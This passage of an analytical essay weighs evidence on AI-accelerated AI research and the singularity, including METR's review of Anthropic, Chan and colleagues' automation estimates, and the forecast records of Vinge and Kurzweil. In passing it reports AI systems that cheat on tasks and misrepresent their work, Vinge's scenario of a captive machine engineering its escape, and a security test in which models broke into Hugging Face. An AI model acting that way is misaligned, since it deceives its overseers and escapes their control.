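Counting lines of code exaggerates the change even more. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but a program with eight times as many lines isn't eight times as useful. Someone also has to decide whether the code is good enough. A study by Parker Whitfill and others, which Chan and colleagues cite, found that real software projects would reject many of the code changes that pass a standard programming test.

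In September 2026, OpenAI said that it had built an "automated research intern", which therandomarchivist describes as a system that can handle well-defined research tasks under human direction. By August, OpenAI's researchers were running AI agents for 3.1 workdays for every day that a person worked. This figure measures how long the agents ran, not how much they got done. Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours. A system that needs help that often can still save a researcher a lot of time, but OpenAI is some way from fully automating research.

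OpenAI and Google both say that their staff use AI in nearly all technical work. That may well be true, but it is little evidence of how much AI contributes to their research, since almost every researcher also uses a search engine.

Outside reviewers have sometimes found companies' internal evidence less convincing than the companies did. Anthropic argued in a report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research, but METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that it did not adequately support this conclusion.

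### Where machines do well at research and where they fail

AI results improve most on tasks that a computer can score. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary of the companies' published test results, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to improve the performance of a program or training method. They usually fail at complex debugging, which requires working out why a large system isn't working properly. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. They add that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done, so their supervisors have to check the work.

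The evidence on choosing what to work on is more mixed. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about the next step in a research project with its researchers' decisions. Mythos Preview's decision was better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models. In another study, reviewers rated research ideas from AI higher than ideas from people. But Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra let AI systems attempt four research projects on their own and found weaknesses in the systems' judgement and execution.

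An idea that looks good on paper can fail when someone tests it, and picking the better of two next steps is much easier than planning a year's research. These results make it less likely that judgement is a permanent obstacle, but they don't show that machines can set the direction of a whole research programme.

Chan and colleagues mention an automated system that came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops can have somewhat laxer standards than the main conference. Still, three years earlier the best systems could do only research tasks that take a person seconds.

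therandomarchivist also reports on a test from October 2026 called RSI Arena. It gave ten AI agents a base language model, which has learned from text but not yet learned to follow instructions, and a budget for experiments. All ten agents turned it into a working assistant. The best of these, which GPT-6 Astra trained, closed about 76% of the gap between the base model and a finished model used for comparison. This is impressive for work without human help, but the agents were repeating a well-known process, and the best one still did it less well than the makers of the finished model. An intelligence explosion requires machines that do better than the existing methods.

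The rate of improvement depends heavily on how it is measured. On TasteVal, a test of whether AI chooses worthwhile experiments, the newsletter reports that performance had recently doubled about every three months when measured by experimental compute, but took 14.6 months to double when measured by the quality of the final result on a fixed budget. The second measure is more relevant to self-sustaining acceleration because it holds the budget fixed.

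### The doubling of pace at Anthropic

The most direct measurement of the pace is newer than the September calibration. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

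METR's overall judgement has a wider margin of error. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR puts the pace at roughly twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, and considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace plausible. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but stresses that this share is very uncertain. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would have added about 0.7 and everything else about 0.2.

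Software efficiency may have sped up more than the index did. The index rises with both training compute and software efficiency, and only efficiency's growth rate seems to have changed. Suppose that in the earlier period training compute grew 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, as estimates for the whole industry suggest. Together they were equivalent to a 13.5-fold increase in computing power each year. Progress at 1.9 times that pace is equivalent to about a 140-fold increase each year. If training compute still grew only 4.5-fold, efficiency must have grown about 31-fold, an exponential growth rate about three times the earlier one.

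These numbers are illustrative, since the industry's averages may not fit Anthropic. The same calculation implies that software is improving about 1.7 times as fast as before at the bottom of METR's range, and nearly six times as fast at the top. But the calculation shows why a doubling of the index's pace is a bigger change than it sounds.

On these figures, software efficiency has almost certainly been growing faster than human research effort, since no company multiplies its staff 31-fold in a year. It is much less clear whether efficiency has grown faster than total research effort, which includes work done by machines. According to therandomarchivist, Anthropic had about 30,000 research and engineering agents active at the same time in August.

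AI has not fully automated research. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a response from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He says METR concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to model training. He agrees with many of METR's findings and says AI is speeding up research, though it is hard to tell exactly how much.

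Self-sustaining acceleration is the hardest of the three to judge. METR found that the growth of training compute had not sped up, but Anthropic was still adding chips all year, so the condition that outside inputs stay constant was not met. The first large wave of machine researchers would also bring a one-time jump in speed, even if the return to research were too low to sustain the acceleration. One year of faster progress therefore can't show whether the acceleration is self-sustaining.

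Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure. In informal polls in October, they estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The September calibration would have required about that gain for 16 index points, though the internal model has presumably gained more. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People had answered with little thought, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster to the same degree. If staff were 12 times as productive and the company improved its models only twice as fast, something other than their labour must be limiting its progress.

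METR also gives two reasons the doubling may be misleading. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress on those may have been faster than progress on other tasks. The earlier period might also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look fast. On the other hand, METR notes that automating more research tasks could speed up progress further.

The estimates also depend on which models are counted. Anthropic estimated that progress was at least 1.5 times the old pace when it released Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 times when it released Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. The blogger thezvi believes that a dangerous acceleration is under way, but accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could suggest that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise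 continued at its old rate.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd argues that AI's help to researchers was probably too small to explain the Mythos jump. He cites an internal survey of 18 researchers in which only one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist. If he is right, part of the jump came from something else, such as a lucky idea or a larger training run, and there is no reason to expect another jump on schedule. The best evidence against his argument is that unreleased models have kept up the faster pace since then, but outsiders can't test those models.

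The public also cannot check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. McCandlish says that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and might help other companies go faster. This is a fair reason, but the removals leave the public relying on METR's judgement where the evidence is hardest to interpret. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months. It has little confidence in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

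The doubling might also matter under Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR compared the report with the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. Anthropic has promised its own analysis.

### What full automation might do

In a September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues ask what would happen if machines did all the work of AI research. The paper carries unusual weight because its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic. The paper uses "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less, which doesn't require growth to become infinite.

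OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, every day. In one set of research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an AI workforce that could do about 20 million days of research work per day. This estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, and it assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's.

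Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers, so even the low end of this range, two million, would be an enormous increase. But the calculation counts all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, including what now serves its customers. The machine researchers would also have to share the compute for experiments that a few thousand people use now.

Their estimate of the later acceleration uses the returns to research that Ho and Whitfill calculated for three areas of AI. The central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold. The duplication parameter λ averages 1.40 across the three areas, and the difficulty parameter β averages 1.01. At these values, each doubling of software efficiency raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times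 as fast as at the start, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The range of returns understates the uncertainty in this calculation. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which implies that each researcher becomes more productive as others are added. Economists usually expect the opposite, because researchers duplicate each other's work. How quickly progress accelerates also depends on the difference λ − β, not just on the return. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.43, the return is about the same, but the tenfold speedup takes about three years.

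The returns are also uncertain. Their 90% ranges are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values below the threshold of 1. Applying Ho and Whitfill's two-thirds weight for experimental compute would also cut the central values to between 0.4 and 0.6.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge many of these problems. They add that some of the gains credited to better software may have depended on growing computing power, which would make the measured returns too high. Most estimates also ignore improvements that come after the first stage of training, which could make the measured returns too low.

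They accept the September calibration's result that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold, but they expect newer systems to be getting close. They argue for urgency mostly because so much is at stake if the threshold is near. That argument doesn't require the tenfold speedup to be likely, and I find it much more convincing than the date the equation gives.

Better measurements would narrow the disagreement considerably. Companies know how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, but they publish very little of this information. Chan's group wants governments to consider requiring companies to report these figures. Cunningham and colleagues would ideally like a company to randomly vary how much labour and computing power its teams get, then measure each team's progress. Since that would be expensive, they suggest using AI agents to vary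 the amount of labour. The company could, even more cheaply, ask its research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

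## What the singularity concept predicts and how its forecasts have fared

METR could measure the pace of research at Anthropic because it asked a narrow question about one company. The singularity concept is harder to test because its supporters make several claims, and an observation that refutes one may not refute the others.

Accelerating change is the easiest of Yudkowsky's three schools to test. If the doubling times of important technologies stayed the same or lengthened for several decades while global research spending didn't fall, then technology would not be speeding up its own progress. The school's strong claim, that smooth curves can be used to predict when inventions will arrive, fails whenever inventions don't arrive when predicted.

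The intelligence explosion is a conditional claim about what happens once machines design machines. Slow progress by human researchers therefore can't refute it, and a missed date shows only that the forecaster misjudged when such machines would exist. No company has run the right test, which would be to automate all its AI research, buy no more chips and track its growth rate. If the rate fell year after year, Good's inference would be wrong for software.

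Vinge's school would be wrong if superhuman machines arrived and people could still predict events as well as before. A single successful, substantive forecast would disprove its strong claim, that the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable. Nobody can test either claim until the machines exist.

### Vinge's limit to prediction

Vinge called the singularity a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He argued that the change would be as great as the one from the lower animals to humans, so human experience would be a poor guide to it. When he considered what might happen a month or two after a superhuman mind appeared, he admitted that he had only analogies.

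In its absolute form, this claim cannot be tested. If people can foresee nothing about the world after the singularity, human extinction, widespread wealth and a world much like today's all fit the claim equally well.

Robin Hanson ran into a milder version of the problem in 1998, when he tried to get the Extropians' email list to debate one precise claim. In *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Vinge reduced his view to two statements, that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of further technical progress and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier ones. Hanson gave up, complaining that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge had strong opinions about when the changes would come and how fast, but they weren't part of his concept,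 so no evidence about dates or speeds could count against it.

"Less understandable" is a much weaker claim than "unknowable", and easier to defend. In the same discussion, Hal Finney examined the popular comparison in which people are to superhuman minds as insects are to people. Insects don't understand humans, but a butterfly flies away from large animals, which helps it escape a person trying to catch it. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have long thrived among humans. Finney concluded that people might get some simple facts about superhuman minds right while missing nearly everything those minds think about.

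Some of these simple facts are about physics. However intelligent a machine is, it needs energy, gives off heat and can't send a signal faster than light. Others are about incentives. Vinge himself relied on these when he argued that laws against superhuman machines would fail because the economic and military advantages of automation are so large that somebody else would build the machines first.

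Vinge predicted in some detail how such a mind would behave in captivity, although its behaviour is supposed to be impossible to forecast. If it thought a million times faster than its keepers, it would have about 19,000 years to plan its escape for every week that passed outside. Vinge had little doubt that it could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free.

Part of the explanation is that Vinge distinguished between two kinds of superhuman mind. The captive is only "weakly" superhuman, since it thinks like a person but faster. A "strongly" superhuman mind would differ in kind from a human one. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed through a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. His limit is most plausible for strongly superhuman minds. Forecasts in which AI companies run millions of machine researchers of roughly human ability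 concern the weak kind, so the limit is no reason to exempt them from testing.

Vinge also predicted what would happen as the singularity approached. He expected automation to take over increasingly high-level jobs until it caused large-scale unemployment. He expected radical ideas to become familiar ever faster, and reported that the delay had already shrunk from decades to about eighteen months, though he acknowledged that his imagination might be failing with age. He also thought people would commonly talk about the singularity before it happened.

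People certainly talk about the singularity more, but this is weak evidence because executives have commercial reasons to use an exciting word. The evidence on jobs is mixed. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that large employers are adding staff again, in some cases because of AI's costs and limitations. However, Vinge said that a levelling-off of computer hardware in the early 2000s would show that no singularity was coming, and this did not happen.

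### The dated forecasts

Vinge quotes I. J. Good's prediction that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, and in November 2026 AI still could not independently make the most important contributions to training AI models, so Good was early by at least a quarter of a century. But he claimed only better than even odds, so a single miss is weak evidence about his judgement.

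Vinge knew that such forecasts are often pushed back, and he cited the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been promising success in thirty years for the past thirty years. To avoid the same ambiguity, he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and the window has four years left. However, his paper opened with the prediction that the technological means to create it would exist within thirty years, and that deadline passed in March 2023.

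He was less confident than the window suggests. In 1998 he gave Finney and colleagues a ranking of the possible outcomes. A very sudden takeoff across many small connected devices came first. No singularity at all came second, because engineers would never learn to manage the complexity of large software.

According to Shivam's *AI singularity explained*, Kurzweil expects machines to reach human-level intelligence by around 2029 and human and machine intelligence to merge by around 2045. Neither date has arrived, so for now the best evidence is how his earlier predictions turned out.

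In 2010, Kurzweil reviewed 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and counted 127 of them, or 86%, as correct or essentially correct. Outside volunteers who graded a set of his predictions for 2009 found about half of them right and half wrong. A comment on *Assessing Kurzweil*, a discussion of the volunteers' grading, suggests two innocent reasons for such a gap. If a prediction is unclear, graders may misread it, and a misread prediction will usually look false. If it is vague, the grade depends on how charitable the grader is.

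Many of the predictions also have several parts. One reader who repeated the exercise gave Kurzweil only 10% to 20%, because he counted a prediction as true only if every part was basically right. The same predictions would have scored higher if they had been split into single sentences. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) takes Kurzweil's predictions as one of five case studies, and begins with a scheme for breaking such predictions down and classifying them.

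His predictions for 2019, which he had published twenty years earlier, did much worse. Thirty-four volunteers graded 105 separate statements, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results:

| Verdict | Share |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 52% |

The graders were unanimous on five predictions, all about virtual reality and all judged false. One was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images. The graders were most satisfied with the prediction that a human underclass would still exist. A more impressive success was his forecast that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption and still worry about privacy, because some database would record almost every move they made.

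Some of Ray Kurzweil's defenders say that he is right about the technology but wrong about the timing. If he is ten years early, most of his predictions for 2019 should come true by 2029, and if things take twice as long as he expects, by 2039. He dated the singularity to 2045 in a 2005 book, so the same corrections would move it to 2055 or 2085.

Kurzweil can't treat timing as a minor detail, though. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he says he began studying rates of change because technology businesses fail mostly because of bad timing.

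Kurzweil's record on virtual reality may not tell us much about his record on AI, because headset sales depend on price and taste as well as on what engineers can build. Similarly, remote teaching was technically possible for years before the pandemic made it normal in 2020. Forecasts of what machines will be able to do don't depend on whether people adopt the technology. Still, a reader who knew only that three-quarters of Kurzweil's twenty-year predictions had not come true would be right to be cautious about his forty-year prediction.

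Critics have compared the singularity with religious prophecy because predicted dates pass without the event and proponents promise escape from the human body. Some call it "the rapture of the nerds". Vinge himself used religious language, imagining a universe full of "benevolent gods" and adding that he might wish to become one. The comparison is a fair warning about wishful thinking and about believers who reinterpret a prophecy after it fails, but it isn't evidence about machines. Researchers can try to gauge the strength of the process Good described by measuring the return to research, which doesn't depend on whether anyone hopes for immortality.

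### Nordhaus's economic tests

The economist William Nordhaus has made the most systematic attempt to look for a singularity in ordinary statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), a first version of which he circulated in 2015, he asks whether information technology is about to make economic growth accelerate sharply.

*Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post by Hanson, describes one of his simulations, in which the number of workers stays constant and technology makes capital 10% more effective every year. The elasticity of substitution between workers and information capital, such as computers and software, is 1.25, so firms can keep replacing people with machines indefinitely.

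A simplified version of the calculation shows why growth takes off. With a constant workforce,

growth of output = capital's share of income × (growth of capital + 10%)

If capital grows as fast as output, this becomes

growth of output = 10% × share ÷ (1 − share)

Output grows by 5% a year if capital earns a third of all income, 10% if it earns half and 30% if three-quarters. Capital's share keeps rising because machines keep getting better relative to workers, so growth accelerates. Wages grow at four-fifths the rate of output (1 divided by 1.25), so they accelerate too, even as workers' share of income shrinks.

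In this model, technology improves at a constant rate of 10%. Output has a singularity, but innovation never speeds up, so Nordhaus's tests are more relevant to the economic consequences of better machines than to whether research can be done without people.

He derived six predictions about the economy and compared them with the data. A seventh test concerns the elasticity. The results below come from Hanson's post and from *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online forum's discussion of the paper.

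| What a coming singularity should bring | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faster productivity growth | Productivity growth was slowing | Fails |
| Capital's share of income heading for 100% | It was rising by about half a percentage point a year | Passes, but about a century away |
| Rapidly falling prices for capital goods | Outside computing, they were falling slowly | Fails |
| More capital relative to output | The ratio was slowly falling | Fails |
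| Information making up most of the capital stock | Its share was rising | Passes, but more than a century away |
| Faster wage growth | Wage growth was slowing | Fails |
| An elasticity of substitution above 1 | The best estimates were below 1 | Fails |

Nordhaus concluded that "the growth Singularity is not near", which in practice meant not before 2100. The last row is the most damaging for his model because, if the elasticity is below 1, better machines make labour the scarce input, capital's share falls and growth doesn't take off.

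Hanson thought Nordhaus's paper set a good standard, but said its economic model of a singularity was far from the only one possible and challenged others to find a simple one that fitted the data better. Some people in the forum discussion were less impressed, and one objected that Nordhaus had used a small amount of fairly short-term data and a model with strong assumptions about what technological change looks like. Roodman's curve, which covers twelve thousand years of world output, gives a much earlier date, but it doesn't allow for the tendency of slow periods to last. The same participant estimated that the recent stagnation should delay Roodman's date by at least twenty to forty years, and that the chance of a singularity by 2100 is probably below 50% on this kind of economic evidence alone.

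Ten years after Nordhaus's first version, the broadest indicator, growth in the world economy, was still about 3% a year. The creation of new businesses shows stronger signs of acceleration. The payment company Stripe told Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, that new sign-ups in 2026 were up 50% on the year before, its largest increase ever, and that the median new customer was earning 50% more than the previous year's newcomers had at the same stage. An analysis of US Census Bureau data by the Nasdaq Economic Institute found 20% more one-person firms since 2025, but hardly any change in the formation of larger ones.

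These figures are consistent with AI agents letting one person do the work of several. But they don't measure productivity, since a programmer who leaves a job to do the same work alone adds a firm to the statistics without increasing output. Stripe's customers are also unusually likely to be internet businesses, where AI helps most.

### How much warning would the statistics give?

Nordhaus's tests are good at detecting a gradual takeoff, in which computers take over the economy, but an abrupt one might give little warning. For example, an AI industry might make up 0.1% of an economy and double every year while everything else grows by 3%.

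| Years from the start | AI industry's share of the economy | Growth of the whole economy over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 5.6% |
| 8 | 17% | 19% |
| 10 | 43% | 45% |

For the first three years, an economist would have trouble telling this acceleration from an ordinary good year. Five years later, growth would be close to 20%. Official statistics also appear with a delay, and revisions can be as large as the early increase in growth.

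The example assumes that customers keep paying for everything the industry can produce. If the price of AI services falls as fast as their quantity rises, the industry's share of spending stays at 0.1% and the economy barely changes, as happened with many earlier gains in computing. So the tests are some evidence against an abrupt takeoff, because they show how far the economy was from being dominated by one cheap input. They also refute the claim that the whole economy has already taken off, but they can't rule out a takeoff that begins next year in a few laboratories.

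### Definitions with a number in them

To avoid Hanson's complaint about vagueness, some forecasters have proposed thresholds. The best known is Davidson's "explosive growth", in which world output grows by more than 30% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse prefer a threshold of a century's worth of technological progress in a decade.

Davidson's threshold of 30% annual growth is close to MacAskill and Moorhouse's threshold of a century of progress in a decade if progress means output. Output grows almost 14-fold in ten years at 30%, which would take 89 years at today's 3%. Fitting a full century of 3% growth into a decade would require about 34% a year. If progress instead means the technology level, which MacAskill and Moorhouse assume rises by only 1.25% a year, fitting a century of it into a decade requires technology to improve by about 13% a year. The world could therefore pass their threshold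 without passing Davidson's.

Governments already measure output, which is a major advantage of using it. However, output would not reveal a superhuman machine that its owners kept in a laboratory or that regulators kept out of most jobs. It could also give a false alarm, since an economy can grow very quickly while rebuilding after a disaster. The measure of technology is closer to what futurists have in mind, but nobody agrees on how to count a century of progress in medicine or mathematics.

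Neither threshold refers to human effort. A world with ten times as many human scientists might pass the second threshold without any of the three kinds of separation from human work. Determining whether innovation has become independent of people therefore also requires knowing its inputs.

### Has it already begun?

In August 2026 Stripe's founders, Patrick and John Collison, told their investors that the world had entered the singularity "as of January 1st" and that the company had been operating on that basis. Kahn found several technology leaders who agreed. Elon Musk had announced the singularity in January and Altman in July, and Jack Clark of Anthropic told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun that year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind more cautiously placed humanity "in the foothills".

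*The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) opens with the claim that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". Altman describes several feedback loops: scientists who say AI makes them two or three times as productive, profits that pay for more data centres, and robots that may one day build other robots. He calls the use of AI in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", but says it isn't the same as a system rewriting its own code without human help.

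The essay borrows Vinge's image of an event horizon but not his claim that we can't predict what lies beyond it. A few paragraphs after saying we have passed the event horizon, Altman predicts that 2026 will likely bring systems with novel insights, that 2027 may bring robots that do real-world tasks, and that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. He expects progress to follow "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. That describes an exponential, which has no point at which a takeoff could start.

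His forecasts are at least clear enough to check. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, however, reports his cautious sentence about robots as a prediction that they will be commonplace by 2027. His forecast for 2026 has come true. In July, Anthropic's Fable 5 model helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical problem open for decades, as Shivam reports. In October, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model on more than 370 open problems.

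Those papers also give some support to Clark's version of the claim, in which the singularity is the moment when AI speeds up science so much that people struggle to keep up. Kahn says mathematicians may need months or even years to work through the proofs, so people are already behind in one field. But mathematics suits machines unusually well, so this is weak evidence about biology or engineering.

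Shorter gaps between AI model releases don't necessarily mean faster progress, because companies decide for themselves what to call a new model. Shivam cites Forbes figures in which the gap between Anthropic's leading models fell from 444 days to 186 and then to 73, which seems to support the claim of general acceleration. If each later gap had been 40% as long as the one before, the company would have released infinitely many models within the next seven weeks. Instead, the gaps levelled off at about 60 days in 2026.

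On Good's definition, the singularity has not begun. The computer scientist Stuart Russell doubted that even Altman believed it had, because Altman had recently said that AI might do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Roman Yampolskiy, who also studies the risks of AI, told the same reporters that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity". Marcus goes through other definitions and finds that the world meets none of them. People have not merged with computers, they can still switch the machines off, and there is no general abundance.

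The writer James Barrat disagrees about the last point. He told Business Insider that AI had already "slipped from our control", and cited a July security test during which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Marcus replies that a person started the test with the usual safeguards off, and that a physical barrier would have prevented the break-in. Losing control of a machine is different from technology accelerating, since a machine could escape from its owners even when progress was slow.

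Nick Bostrom sees only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, partly because current systems don't keep learning while they work. He adds that the singularity may resemble a fall into a black hole, where the traveller notices nothing special on crossing the horizon. If so, Altman and the Collisons, who say the crossing has happened, can't tell whether it has.

A loose enough definition puts the singularity much further back. In 1998 Damien Sullivan, another contributor to the posts by Finney and colleagues, argued that companies and markets are already superhuman intelligences. No single person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet an organization of ordinary people designs and builds it. On that view, the singularity came with language, money, writing and law. Vinge recalled someone at a 1982 conference who thought it had happened centuries ago.

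Altman's essay contains a stricter standard than the one he now uses. He wrote that if AI let people do "a decade's worth of research in a year", the rate of progress would obviously be quite different. That is a tenfold speedup, the same as a century in a decade. METR's best estimate of the speedup at Anthropic, in the field where AI should help most, was about twofold.
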